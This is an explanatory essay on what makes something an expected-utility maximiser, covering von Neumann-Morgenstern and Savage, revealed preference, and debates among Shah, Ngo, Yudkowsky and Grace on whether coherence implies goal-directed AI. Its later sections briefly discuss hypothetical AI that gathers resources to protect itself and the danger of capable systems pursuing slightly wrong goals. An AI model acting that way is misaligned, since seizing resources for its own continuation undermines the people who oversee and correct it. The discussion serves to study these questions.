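# What counts as an expected-utility maximiser: behaviour, world models and planning

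## Expected utility and four test cases

An expected-utility maximiser is an agent that chooses the available act whose possible outcomes have the highest average value, weighted by probability. The idea belongs to decision theory, the study of how choices fit with beliefs and desires. Economists use it to model buyers and firms, philosophers treat it as an account of rational choice, and much AI research uses it as the default model of an agent.

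The definition, like the mathematics of expected utility, leaves open what makes something an expected-utility maximiser. It may be enough that its choices follow the right pattern, or it may have to make them by internally forecasting what each act would lead to and comparing the forecasts.

### Acts, states and outcomes

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* uses the running example of a walker deciding whether to bring an umbrella. The walker's acts are taking the umbrella and leaving it at home. The states are facts outside the walker's control that affect the outcome, in this case rain or no rain. An act and a state together produce an outcome, which is something the walker cares about for its own sake, such as getting wet.

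A state here is one way the uncertain facts may turn out. It differs from a world state, which is the condition of the world at one time. An outcome can be almost anything that can be given a value, including a world state or a history, which is the full sequence of observations and actions up to some time.

A utility function U gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. The expected utility of an act a is then

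EU(a) = sum over outcomes o of P(o given a) × U(o)

where P(o given a) is the probability that o comes about if the agent does a. Suppose the chance of rain is 0.6 and the walker's utilities are as follows.

| Act | Rain (0.6) | No rain (0.4) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take umbrella | dry, encumbered: 5 | dry, encumbered: 5 | 5 |
| Leave umbrella | wet: 0 | dry, unencumbered: 10 | 4 |

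Taking the umbrella yields 5 whatever the weather. Leaving it yields 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it. Suppose the utilities were instead 4 for dry and encumbered, 2 for wet and 8 for dry and unencumbered. The order of the outcomes would be the same, but taking the umbrella would yield 4 and leaving it would yield 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so the walker should leave it. The theory therefore needs a utility function that represents the sizes of the gaps between outcomes as well as their order.

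Most decision theorists take the probabilities to be the agent's own degrees of belief, though objective chances fit the formula equally well. They disagree about what "given" means. On one view it covers everything the act is evidence for, and on another only what the act would cause. The two views can recommend different acts when someone has predicted the choice and arranged the prizes accordingly. They agree about the umbrella, since packing one neither causes rain nor is evidence of it.

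Contemporary theorists mostly treat utility as a measure of preference, so an agent who would rather give to charity than dine lavishly has a higher utility for giving. Utility does not have to be pleasure or self-interest, and it is not the same as money. Daniel Bernoulli pointed out in 1738 that a rich man may sensibly pay 9,000 ducats for an even chance at 20,000 while a pauper should not, although the sums are the same for both.

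### Where the numbers come from

If utility measures preference, we need to explain how preferences could determine not just the order of utilities but also the relative sizes of the gaps between them. In the early twentieth century, economists known as ordinalists thought this was impossible. Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* illustrates their objection with someone who chooses tea over coffee and coffee over milk. The utilities 3, 2 and 1 fit those choices, but so do 100, 0 and −8. On that evidence alone, whether an act maximises expected utility would often depend on an arbitrary choice of numbers.

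Looking at choices between gambles solves this problem, as Frank Ramsey found in 1926 and the mathematician John von Neumann later rediscovered. *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, the 1944 book by von Neumann and Morgenstern, also uses the example of tea, coffee and milk. The drinker chooses between a cup of coffee and a gamble with equal chances of tea or milk. A drinker who takes the gamble shows that they prefer tea to coffee more strongly than they prefer coffee to milk.

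With other probabilities the method gives exact values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) describes a traveller who ranks Cardiff above Bangkok and Bangkok above Amsterdam. Suppose the traveller is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam has utility 0 and Cardiff 1, Bangkok must have utility 3/4. If Amsterdam has 1 and Cardiff 5, Bangkok must have 4. The two scales differ as Celsius and Fahrenheit do. The zero and the size of the unit are conventions, and the traveller's preferences determine everything else.

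The method works only if the preferences meet certain conditions, usually stated today as four axioms. The axioms apply to preferences over lotteries, including lotteries whose prizes are other lotteries.

- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if B is at least as good as A for the agent, and C at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A.
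- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: if B is at least as good as A, then replacing A with B inside a larger lottery, with everything else left alone, never makes that lottery worse.

People accept a very small chance of death for ten dollars when they cross the street to pick up a ten-dollar bill. This is consistent with continuity, which can look wrong at first because hardly anyone thinks they would take such a gamble. The evidence against independence is stronger, since in some well-known experiments many people violate it and see nothing wrong with having done so.

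The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem is that an agent's preferences over lotteries satisfy these axioms if and only if some utility function represents them, meaning that the agent prefers one lottery to another exactly when the first has higher expected utility. The theorem also assumes that only the final odds of each prize matter, however many stages the lottery has. The utility function is unique up to scale and zero point. If U represents the preferences, then the functions that represent them are exactly those of the form x × U + y, where x is any positive number and y is any number.

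This is a strong result, but it doesn't make it meaningful to say that one outcome has twice the utility of another, because moving the zero point changes the ratio. It also gives no way to compare one person's utilities with another's. The theorem takes preferences as given, and the utilities summarise them. Von Neumann and Morgenstern wrote that they had practically defined utility as "that thing for which the calculus of mathematical expectations is legitimate". The definition still has content, because an agent whose preferences break an axiom has no utility function whose expected value represents those preferences.

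### Savage and real uncertainty

Most decisions, unlike lotteries, do not come with stated probabilities. A mountaineer considering a summit attempt may have weather statistics, but still has to judge how well they apply to that day. The statistician Leonard Savage set out to cover such cases by deriving both probabilities and utilities from preferences.

Savage (1972) uses the example of making an omelet in *Foundations of Statistics*. Five good eggs are already in the bowl, and a sixth, which may be rotten, lies beside it. The cook can break the sixth egg into the bowl, break it into a saucer to inspect it, or throw it away. Savage identifies each act with its outcomes in each state, so an act is a function from states to outcomes. Breaking the egg into the bowl is the function that gives a six-egg omelet if the egg is good, and no omelet and five good eggs destroyed if it is rotten.

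An agent's beliefs can then be inferred from its bets. If it would rather receive a prize when event E happens than the same prize when event F happens, it counts E as more likely than F. Savage proved that if preferences over acts satisfy six axioms, these comparisons determine a unique probability function. Together with a utility function, again unique up to scale and zero, this probability function represents the agent as maximising expected utility.

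Savage's theory requires the agent to have preferences over every possible assignment of outcomes to states, and many of these assignments are acts nobody could perform. One results in a miserable wet stroll whether or not it rains. Another results in total bliss for everyone in every state, including those in which a meteor has wiped out humanity. Describing outcomes in more detail creates more impossible acts. If "lemonade in hot weather" is an outcome, then some act has to produce it when the weather is cold. Richard Jeffrey's later theory avoids the impossible acts, but in it the agent's preferences no longer determine a single probability function.

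These theorems require a complete set of preferences, mostly about options the agent will never face and, in Savage's case, even about options that could not exist. Someone trying to infer utilities from behaviour has only a record of actual choices, which gives much less information, however long it is.

Savage also treated a sequence of decisions as a single decision. For example, "Break the egg into the bowl, and in case of disaster have toast" counts as one act. In the limiting case, the agent makes a single choice among policies, where a policy is a rule that gives an action, or probabilities of actions, for every history. Savage thought it was "utterly ridiculous" to ask a person to do this for a whole life, and that it was beyond human power even for a picnic or a game of chess.

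### A standard for choices, not a procedure

Neither theorem describes how the preferences arise or what happens inside the agent when it acts. Theorists disagree about what a preference is. Many economists identify it with choice behaviour, or with dispositions to choose. Most philosophers, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on decision theory, take it to be a judgement that explains the choice. The difference affects how plausible the axioms are. Completeness, for example, is almost automatic if preference is just choice, since the agent has to do something. But the proofs are valid on either view.

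Schwarz makes the same point about the rule "maximise expected utility" itself. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* explains that the rule specifies which acts a rational agent chooses, given its beliefs and desires, and leaves open how the agent arrives at them. Someone walking to the shop for soap could at any moment turn round, start running or hum the national anthem, but the rule does not require them to work out the expected utility of every option at every step, as some writers have thought. A musician who stopped to evaluate every possible next note would ruin the performance. Habit is often enough. Most people brush their teeth in the morning without deliberating, and doing so may well be the best thing they could do at that moment.

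In a blog post, *Is it ever rational to calculate expected utilities?*, Schwarz takes this to a surprising conclusion. An agent at a fork can go left, go right, or sit down to calculate which is better and then go that way. Let p be the probability that the calculation ends in going left, and let c be its cost in time and effort, taken here as a fixed amount of utility. If the result of the calculation is independent of the unknown facts about the road, then

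EU(calculate) = p × EU(left) + (1 − p) × EU(right) − c

A weighted average of two numbers is never larger than the larger of them. Calculating therefore always scores below the better of the two direct options, so an expected-utility maximiser would never calculate.

This cannot be good advice for people, and Schwarz does not offer it as such. The theory idealises its agent as already certain of everything that follows from what it knows, so the agent has nothing to find out by calculating. But almost everyone would fail if offered £100 to find the prime factors of 82,717 within ten seconds, although the answer (181 and 457) follows from arithmetic they accept. Stopping to think can obviously be worthwhile for such limited agents, but saying when requires a theory of them, which the expected-utility rule is not. The argument supports only the fairly modest conclusion that perfect conformity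 to the standard is not evidence of calculation, and in the idealised case would even be evidence against it.

Having a utility function is also different from merely being describable by one, a point that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on expected utility attributes to the philosophers Jean Hampton, Lyle Zynda, Christopher Meacham and Jonathan Weisberg. If an agent's preferences fit the theory, one can describe it as maximising expected utility with coherent degrees of belief. One can also describe the same preferences as those of an agent that has incoherent degrees of belief and fails to maximise expected utility. The preferences alone do not favour the first description. A defender can reply that having certain utilities simply means having the corresponding preferences, but must then explain why the expected-utility description is more useful.

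### Four cases and three readings

Four examples help to keep these distinctions apart.

A thermostat switches the heating on when the room falls below a set temperature and off when it rises above it. This keeps the room close to that temperature as the weather changes, even though the thermostat doesn't compare alternatives.

Natural selection is the process by which heritable traits become more common when they help their bearers leave more offspring. Over many generations it produces eyes, wings and instincts that look like solutions to problems, although nobody surveys the options in advance.

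A chess program that searches ahead generates sequences of its own moves and the opponent's replies, down to some depth. It scores the positions it reaches and plays the move that leads to the best score against strong replies. It is still far from the ideal agent of the theory. Ernst Zermelo proved in 1913 that perfect play settles the result of chess from the start, so an ideal player would know the result before the first move.

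People plan some things and do others out of habit. They also forget the soap they went out to buy, and take the road along the highway because they did not think of the nicer path through the park.

Whether any of the four "maximises expected utility" depends on what the phrase means, and people use it in at least three ways.

On a behavioural reading, a system is an expected-utility maximiser if, for some utility function and some probabilities, everything it does has the highest expected utility available. How strict this condition is depends on what can count as an outcome. If outcomes can be whole histories, every policy maximises expected utility for some utility function.

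On a predictive reading, a system counts as an expected-utility maximiser if treating it as pursuing certain outcomes, given certain information, predicts its behaviour better than other available descriptions, such as a description of its parts. This is a stronger requirement than fitting its behaviour. Economists often use the theory this way, without supposing that it describes anyone's psychology. Savage accepted that the axioms could serve as a "crude and shallow empirical theory" of how people decide, and thought that everyone relies on some of it to predict what others will do.

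The process reading concerns what causes a system's choices. Something inside the system must forecast the outcomes of the available acts, weigh those outcomes by probability and value, and select an act by comparing the results. Two systems can make all the same choices and still differ in this respect. For example, a table that listed the searching program's move for every chess position would play the same games as the program, but only the program would look ahead.

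## Reading a utility function off behaviour

On the behavioural reading, a system is an expected-utility maximiser if its choices maximise expected utility under some utility function, regardless of how it makes them. So both the table of chess moves and the program that searches ahead qualify, or neither does.

The idea comes from economics. Economists can observe what people buy and at what price, but not what they think. The theory of revealed preference, which Paul Samuelson pioneered in the 1930s, infers people's preferences from their choices. A shopper who takes tea when coffee costs the same has revealed a preference for tea. If the shopper's choices never form a cycle, such as tea over coffee, coffee over juice and juice over tea, some utility function fits them. The function assigns a number to each option, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that saying the preferences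 maximise utility means only that they always favour the option with the higher number.

A review of José Luis Bermúdez's *Decision Theory and Rationality* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews explains that economists who identify preference with choice see no difference between what an agent chooses and what it prefers. This makes preferences easy to measure, but if a preference is the choice itself, it can't also cause that choice.

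### Billiard players and leaves

Milton Friedman gave the best-known defence of ignoring how decisions are made. In 1953 he argued that we could predict an expert billiard player's shots very well by supposing that the player knows the formulas for the best directions of travel, judges the angles exactly by eye and calculates at lightning speed. No player does this, but the predictions are good because anyone who couldn't reach much the same result by some means would not be an expert. Friedman thought that firms also behave, in many circumstances, as if they knew their cost and demand curves and solved the equations for the highest expected return.

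Another of Friedman's examples involves no mind. Suppose the leaves of a tree are positioned as if each one sought the most sunlight it could get, given where its neighbours are. Then leaves should be denser on the south side of a tree than on the north, but less so on the northern slope of a hill, which is roughly what we observe. Leaves grow better where there is more sun, without seeking it. Friedman preferred this explanation to the "as if" one because it belongs to a more general theory that has survived many more tests, not because its assumptions are more realistic.

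Both hypotheses can be tested because they name the maximised quantity in advance. A tree whose leaves crowded into the shade would count against the hypothesis that leaves maximise sunlight. If the hypothesis were only that leaves maximise something, any arrangement of leaves would fit it. Friedman's defence supports testable "as if" hypotheses, but not the claim that a system maximises some unspecified utility function.

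### The mentalist reply

Mentalists, who take preferences and beliefs to be real states of mind, reply that choices are the evidence for a theory of choice but needn't be all the theory is about. In *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, Dietrich and List (2016) make this reply to the economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer, who had argued for a "mindless economics" in which two theories that imply the same choices are the same theory. Dietrich and List point out that archaeologists have only old pots and broken tools as evidence, yet their theories are about how people lived. Likewise, an economist could test theories on choices alone and still hold that the theories are about beliefs and preferences.

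One argument that preferences and beliefs exist relies on an analogy with physics. Physicists accept that electrons exist because their best theories posit them. The best theories of choice posit things that play the role of preferences and beliefs, so by the same reasoning, anyone with no independent reason to doubt those theories should provisionally accept that these things exist too.

The weak point is the phrase "play the role". Functionalists hold that a mental state is whatever plays a certain role, such as moving an agent to act. Clarke objects in *Functionalism and the role of psychology in economics* that functionalist hypotheses reduce to hypotheses about which inputs would lead to which outputs, which a behaviourist can accept. Dietrich and List say they need only a weaker view, on which playing the role is a sign of a mental state without being all there is to it. That avoids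 the reduction but leaves open what else a mental state requires, which we would need to know to decide whether a thermostat has one.

The same preferences fit both an expected-utility maximiser and an agent that has incoherent beliefs and maximises something else, so a mentalist also has to say which description of the agent is correct. In *Realism and representations in decision theory*, Elliott asks whether these descriptions are different psychological models or the same model in different notation.

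The economist Amartya Sen describes a dinner guest who is offered a large, a medium and a small apple and politely takes the medium one. If only the medium and small apples are left, the guest takes the small one. No ranking of the apples fits both choices, because the guest picks medium over small in the first and small over medium in the second. The guest may have complicated preferences about apples in company, or ordinary preferences about apples and a rule of manners that overrides them. Both explanations imply the same two choices. According to Dietrich and List, there can still be a fact about which is right, and the guest's own account or behaviour in new situations may reveal it. They also see no reason to assume in advance that the right explanation will involve maximising a single function. Herbert Simon, for example, proposed that people often settle for an option that is good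 enough.

Philosophers still disagree about whether to prefer the mentalist or the behavioural reading. Okasha (2015), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, argues that the mentalist reading is better for describing how agents choose, but that a theory of how they ought to choose needs the behavioural one. Thoma (2021), in *Folk psychology and the interpretation of decision theory*, defends the economists, arguing that even someone who wants to explain choices by ordinary beliefs and desires should read the preferences in the models as behavioural.

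### A utility function for any policy

Sen's guest does maximise a utility function if an outcome includes whether the apple taken was the biggest on offer. For example, the utility could be 0 for taking the biggest apple, 1 for taking a small apple that isn't the biggest, and 2 for taking a medium apple that isn't the biggest. With all three apples on the plate, the guest takes the medium one. Without the large apple, the medium one is the biggest, so the guest takes the small one.

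Describing the outcomes more finely is a sensible way to account for good manners, but the same method can account for any choices. The philosopher John Broome has pointed out that if we may describe outcomes as finely as we like, requirements such as transitivity can end up ruling nothing out, because we can always explain away an apparent violation by saying that the outcomes differed.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, used an especially simple version of the trick. Take any policy. For each history h and each action a that could follow it, let

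U(h, a) = 1 if the policy takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise

and add up the scores over time. The policy earns a point at every step, which is the most anything can earn.

A robot that only twitches can still maximise a utility function. Suppose it can move left or right, and its wiring makes it move left, right, right and then stop. Let U give one point for each movement that matches what the wiring produces at that step. The robot's actual sequence scores 3, while left, right, left would score 2 and right, left, left would score 0, so the robot maximises U. If random numbers drive the motors instead, we can include each number in the robot's history and define U the same way.

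A thermostat set to 20 degrees responds only to the latest temperature reading. The table lists its utilities next to those of a second thermostat wired backwards.

| Latest reading | Action | Utility, correct wiring | Utility, reversed wiring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 20° | Heating on | 1 | 0 |
| Below 20° | Heating off | 0 | 1 |
| 20° or above | Heating on | 0 | 1 |
| 20° or above | Heating off | 1 | 0 |

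Each device gets a perfect score on its own column. By this criterion, the second is as good a maximiser as the first, even though it will overheat the house in summer and freeze it in winter.

The probabilities make no difference here either. A device that follows its policy gets its point whatever the weather, so we could attribute any beliefs about tomorrow's temperature to the thermostat and it would still maximise expected utility. In Savage's theory an agent's bets reveal its probabilities, but with this utility function the thermostat's choices don't reveal any.

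The formula needs a small repair, which a commenter on Shah's post supplied. Suppose a robot's policy is to twitch once and then switch itself off for good. Following it gives a total utility of 1 + 1 = 2. But a policy also covers histories that never come about, and this one might prescribe further twitching if the robot has somehow failed to switch off. An agent maximising U could then skip the switch-off and twitch ten more times, for a total of 1 + 0 + 10 = 11, so the policy we built U from would no longer maximise it. The repair is to keep utility at 0 for ever after any departure from the policy. Skipping the switch-off then gives a total of only 1, and the policy is best again.

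Shah agreed and explained that the original formula assumed a process that never ends. When every course of action lasts equally long, a lost point can't be made up later, and either version works.

None of this contradicts the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem, under which some preferences have no utility function. Most of the theorem's axioms concern lotteries, and someone who sees only which history an agent brings about, in a world without chance, can't test preferences between lotteries. The only remaining requirement is that preferences don't run in a circle, which can be met by ranking the history that happened above all others. One forum user called the result a Texas Sharpshooter Utility Function, after the marksman who fires at a barn and then paints a target round the bullet hole.

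### From maximising to having goals

Shah wanted to establish that coherence arguments do not show that advanced AI must pursue goals. These arguments say that an agent with inconsistent preferences will accept sure losses. Someone who prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples will pay a penny to swap an apple for a cherry, another to swap the cherry for a banana, and a third to get the apple back. A very capable agent would presumably not let this happen, so its choices should look to us like those of an expected-utility maximiser. Some people concluded that such an agent must also pursue goals, which would be dangerous if the goals were even slightly wrong.

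Shah's argument against that last step runs as follows.

1. Coherence arguments show at most that a capable agent's choices fit some utility function.
2. Every policy fits some utility function.
3. Some policies are not goal-directed.
4. So the fact that an agent's choices fit a utility function does not show that the agent is goal-directed.

The second premise is the construction above, which holds with the repair. Even the fruit trader counts as an expected-utility maximiser if the history containing exactly those trades has the highest utility.

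The third premise relies on examples, since Shah left the meaning of "goal-directed" to intuition. Two examples are the twitching robot and an agent that always chooses the action whose name starts with the letter A. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?*, which sets out the argument in similar steps, adds that the choice of definition doesn't matter as long as it excludes some behaviour. This seems right, because anyone who rejected the premise would have to call all behaviour goal-directed, and then calling an agent goal-directed wouldn't help predict what it will do.

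A reader objected that a twitching robot might be dangerous because it can't twitch if it breaks down, and so might gather resources to protect itself. That would be true of a robot trying to twitch as much as possible, but Shah's robot isn't trying to do anything. Random numbers drive its motor controls, so it won't seek resources. The repaired utility function doesn't favour seeking them either, since a robot that stopped twitching to guard its power supply would score 0 from then on.

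In reply to the objection that the robot is too stupid to be a fair example, Shah noted that one could in principle put an excellent predictor of the future inside it and connect the predictor to nothing. The robot would then contain the information needed to bring about many different outcomes, but it would still just twitch. Shah agreed that nobody would build such a robot, but the case for expecting goals then depends on facts about what people build and why, rather than on a theorem.

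This result is narrower than some readers thought. Shah thought that people will probably build goal-directed systems. Shah also expected an agent with an explicitly represented utility function to behave as if it had goals most of the time, because a function has to be fairly simple for anyone to write it down. The argument also doesn't settle whether the pressure to avoid losses tends to push agents towards goals. Grace (2021) argues against Shah that it does, in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*.

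Ronny Fernandez accepts the argument in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* but thinks a claim close to the one it argues against still holds. If it is a good idea for you to model an agent as an expected-utility maximiser, then its behaviour will seem goal-directed, at least to you. Modelling the twitching robot this way is never a good idea, because you would have to know every twitch before you could write down the utility function.

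### The Roomba and the thermostat

Users of an internet forum had much the same argument about a Roomba, a robotic vacuum cleaner. One held that a Roomba is an expected-utility maximiser, though a rather trivial one, because it behaves as though it values clean rooms and has "beliefs" about things like whether it has just hit a wall.

An opponent who owned a Roomba answered that clean rooms are the purpose of the people who design and use the machine. His Roomba could detect unusually heavy dirt, apparently with an optical sensor in the dust intake, and went over the patch until the dirt was gone, which he was willing to call a purpose of the machine's own. But it could not detect whether the room was clean, and it stopped when the battery ran out or he turned it off. A newer model might track the time since it last picked up dust and how much floor it had covered, and continue until the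 whole room was done, in which case a clean room would be its purpose.

He also said that to prove the original claim, one would have to state the utility function and then show how the machine's physical construction makes it take whichever available action maximises that function. The first user found this absurd, like having to build a suspension bridge to show that such bridges are possible. The owner replied that before anyone had built a suspension bridge, its inventor would have had to show that cables and hangers could hold up the deck.

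The defender then offered a general recipe that treats the utility function as whatever computes the device's outputs from its state and inputs, ranks the possible outputs, and takes the top one. This covers any computable behaviour, including that of a thermostat whose metal strip bends in proportion to the temperature. The owner saw this as the familiar tautology, in which whatever the device does gets utility 1 and everything else gets 0. In a similar exchange, another sceptic offered a utility-based model of the universe that gives the actual universe utility 1 and every other possible universe utility 0.

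The defender's best reply was that a tautology can be useful, as Pythagoras' theorem is. Splitting an agent into a utility function and beliefs separates what stays fixed in it from what its surroundings can change, and lets us see where it is steering. That is a good reason to want such a description, but the recipe doesn't provide one. It only relabels the device's input-output rule as "utility", so someone who already has the rule learns nothing about where the device is steering. A third participant added that motives help us predict people because people can do so many different things. A thermostat can do only a few, and we already know which from its design.

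The defender was right that the framework covers every computable device, so we learn nothing new by finding that it covers the Roomba. The owner's demand concerns the mechanism and is much stricter than the behavioural criterion. It would exclude many systems whose choices fit a utility function perfectly.

### Nothing further to maximise

If utility only summarises an agent's preferences, telling the agent to maximise it is useless, as Dreier (1996) argues in *Rational preference*. An agent whose preferences break the axioms has no utility function whose expected value it could maximise, and one whose preferences satisfy them, and who chooses accordingly, already maximises expected utility. The instruction is also misleading because it suggests that utility is a quantity, like money or pleasure, that exists before anyone constructs the utility function and that the agent should try to increase.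 Dreier proposes replacing it with "Attend to the Axioms!"

The point depends on reading utility off behaviour. If utilities are instead real strengths of desire, as a mentalist may hold, someone can know what they want most and still fail to choose it, and advice to maximise could help them. The point also gives one reason to take seriously Okasha's view that a theory of how to choose needs the behavioural reading, since on that reading the theory requires only consistency.

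Even those demands rule anything out only if we limit what counts as an outcome. If the outcomes are apples, Sen's guest breaks the rules, and if all that matters is how close the room stays to 20 degrees, the thermostat with reversed wiring fails badly. If outcomes can be whole histories, every system passes, including these two. However we describe the outcomes, if two systems have the same policy, the behavioural criterion counts both as maximisers or neither. This holds for a thermostat, a person who works the heating switch by the thermostat's rule, and a computer that forecasts the night's temperatures, compares the possible settings and always picks the one the thermostat would have chosen.

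## World states, histories and the pressure to be consistent

If utility can depend on anything in an agent's history, some utility function fits whatever the agent does. One way to fix the behavioural criterion is to let utility depend only on world states, or only on the final state. Another is to accept only simple utility functions, which excludes any function that has to list the right action for every possible history.

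Suppose the fruit trader starts with an apple and ten pennies, then trades the apple for a cherry, the cherry for a banana and the banana for an apple, paying a penny each time. The table scores this trading in two ways. The first counts only what the trader holds at the end, with 5 points for any fruit and 1 for each penny. The second gives 1 point to the history containing exactly these three trades and 0 to every other history.

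| What the trader does | Final holdings | Utility of holdings | Utility of history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses every trade | apple, 10 pennies | 15 | 0 |
| Stops after one trade | cherry, 9 pennies | 14 | 0 |
| Completes the circle | apple, 7 pennies | 12 | 1 |

If only final holdings count, the trading is a waste under any utility function that rises with money, because the trader could have had the same apple and three more pennies. If the history counts, completing the circle is the best thing the trader can do.

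People sometimes really do value a history. Someone who pays to go to Paris and pays again to come home is back where they started with less money, but as Grace points out, they won't feel that the airline has cheated them.

### States or histories

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms concern an agent's preferences at a single moment, over a set of outcomes of which only one will happen. To apply them to behaviour over time, we first have to say what counts as an outcome. In *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019), the AI researcher Richard Ngo worked out what each choice of outcomes commits us to.

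If they are whole histories of the universe, no series of choices is ever inconsistent. If they are world states, one of which occurs at every moment, then the value V of a state s has to satisfy

V(s) = u(s) + the highest expected V of the next state that any available action offers

where u(s) is a fixed amount for being in s. This is a Bellman equation. An agent is consistent in this sense if, for some u, it always takes the action with the highest expected V. The past matters only as evidence about the present or the future.

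Suppose someone pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley and $50 to return to San Francisco, when they could have stayed put. Their preferences are inconsistent if they are over states, but may be consistent if they are over histories, because the person may simply like travelling in a circle. Ngo's main point is that no theorem requires a utility function to be over states. Anyone who predicts that advanced AI will avoid such circles therefore needs a separate argument that it will have preferences over states, and Ngo knew of no compelling one.

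Restricting utility to states also excludes some sensible aims. An author may want at least one person to read their book in each of the next thousand years. A single state of the world may not contain enough information to tell whether this has happened, since records can disappear or be false. Shah suggested a similar example, a musician who wants to play a whole song and wouldn't be satisfied with playing the last note while falsely believing they had played the rest.

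Also, nobody ever returns to exactly the same state. A traveller who gets back to San Francisco is older and remembers the trip. Strictly speaking, every choice is between new states, so even under the restricted version no choices ever count as inconsistent. In practice we ignore such details. If you refuse an ice cream and accept the same offer a second later, we say you changed your mind, even though the second time you have the memory of refusing. We assume that this memory doesn't matter, but the axioms allow an agent to care about it a great deal.

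Ngo concluded that we should stop using formal consistency to predict real behaviour and instead talk about goal-directedness, which is at least openly subjective. Ngo later lost confidence in these two definitions of consistency but still agreed with the broad argument.

### The money pump

Circular preferences can look reasonable. *Money-Pump Arguments*, a 2022 book by the philosopher Johan Gustafsson, opens with a job candidate in 1955 who has an offer of a full professorship at $5,000 but would rather be an assistant professor at $6,000, because it pays a lot more. The candidate slips the dean $20 to change the contract. If there is also a post of middling rank and salary, and the candidate goes by rank whenever two salaries are close, they may prefer the full professorship to the middling post and the middling post to the assistant professorship. The dean can then collect a bribe for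 each change of contract until the candidate is back at the original offer.

In the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's version, from *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), a single payment is enough. Someone who prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion is about to get a slice of mushroom. They pay a penny to have pineapple instead, then accept a free swap to onion and another back to mushroom. They end up with the slice they would have had anyway, but a penny poorer. Decision theorists call this a dominated strategy because another available strategy, keeping the mushroom slice, is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none. Any of the six consistent rankings of the toppings avoids the loss, and the argument gives no reason to choose one over another.

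Yudkowsky also uses the method to derive quantities. In his example, a hospital administrator has $100 million and cares only about saving as many lives as possible. A liver transplant costs $1 million and saves one life, while a dialysis machine costs $100,000 and saves three. If the administrator paid for the transplant and turned down the machine, switching would save two more lives and leave $900,000 to spend. An administrator who leaves no such improvement behaves as if a life had one consistent price, except in some cases where an option is too big for the remaining budget. The administrator needn't have a price in mind. If they accept every option below $500,000 per life, reject every option above $600,000, and have none in between, their choices fit a price of $510,000 as well as $590,000.

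The same reasoning applies when the agent wants several things. Alice has 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades the 8 apples for 2 oranges, then one orange for 2 apples, then another for 3 apples. This leaves her with 5 apples and 1 orange, so she has lost 3 apples and gained nothing. No single exchange rate between apples and oranges fits all her trades.

Arbital's *Coherence theorems* defines a coherence theorem as one stating that an agent incurs a penalty unless its beliefs or behaviour can be viewed as consistent in a certain way. In each of Yudkowsky's examples, the penalty is losing something we have already assumed the agent wants. Yudkowsky says that logic alone can't prove that the administrator must want to save lives, or that Alice must want apples.

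### Whether training supplies the goals

Years after Shah's 2018 post, Yudkowsky commented under it that Shah had missed how the argument works in practice. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour earned a high score. In almost all such training, the score depends on later outcomes, so strategies that run in circles will score worse. Biological organisms face a similar pressure, which is why most of them behave in daily life as though they had ranked desires. An agent could in principle have an overwhelming preference for histories with circular trades, but training would eliminate it.

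One respondent agreed with much of this but divided the argument into two steps. The first is to show that the agent cares about outcomes, and the second is to show that a very capable agent that cares about outcomes will behave dangerously. The first may well turn out to be true because developers train AI on results, but the theorems don't establish it. The respondent imagined a play stock market in a class of teenagers who don't care how much fake money they end up with and only want the prices to show their favourite funny numbers. That market would be full of easy profits that nobody took.

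Another commenter replied that these teenagers would soon run out of money, leaving the market to players who traded consistently. That is a fair point about markets, where losing money removes your influence, but it applies to AI only if something similar removes systems that fail to pursue outcomes. Training can do this for the outcomes it scores, though how far it does so is an empirical question. If losing pennies doesn't affect an agent's score, training puts no pressure on the agent to stop wasting them.

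### Weak goals and strong goals

Grace makes a claim about tendencies. Pressure towards consistency can make some kinds of behaviour more likely even if it rules none out. It also acts on an agent's internal processes, whether or not an observer could find a utility function that the behaviour maximises.

Grace imagines two parked cars with a couple in each. One couple is enjoying sitting there. In the other car, one person wants to climb a mountain and the other wants to swim in the sea, and neither will give way. Both cars are stationary, but the quarrelling couple will probably drive off once they agree.

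Grace's more realistic example is a software assistant that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to one with morning classes for $7, then takes a $1 discount for going only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 for an evening-only membership, when the original $5 one had no such limit. The assistant might have wanted exactly this sequence of purchases. But if it wants the user to have a good membership and keep their money, and weighs these inconsistently from one comparison to the next, both it and its makers have a reason to change how it weighs them.

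Grace expects such changes to leave an agent with roughly its old aims and less conflict between them. For example, an agent that wavers when offered a red ball for anywhere from ten to fifteen blue balls is more likely to settle on twelve than to start valuing one exact sequence of trades. It should then pursue its aims more effectively because it wastes less.

AI Impacts lists the conditions under which an agent would reform itself in this way. The agent must be able to detect the inconsistency and change its own preferences. The likely losses must be large enough to justify the effort, and the agent must respond to them by becoming consistent, rather than by concluding that losing money is good because each trade was good. Grace notes that humans are still inconsistent after hundreds of thousands of years, so the pressure may often be too weak to matter.

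In a discussion with Shah under the post, Grace distinguished having goals weakly, which means having some drive towards something at least sometimes, from having them strongly, which means pursuing outcomes consistently and effectively. The argument about AI then becomes:

1. There will be superintelligent machines.
2. They will have goals at least weakly.
3. Anything that has goals weakly has a reason to become an expected-utility maximiser, and so to have them strongly.
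4. So there will be superintelligent machines that have goals strongly.

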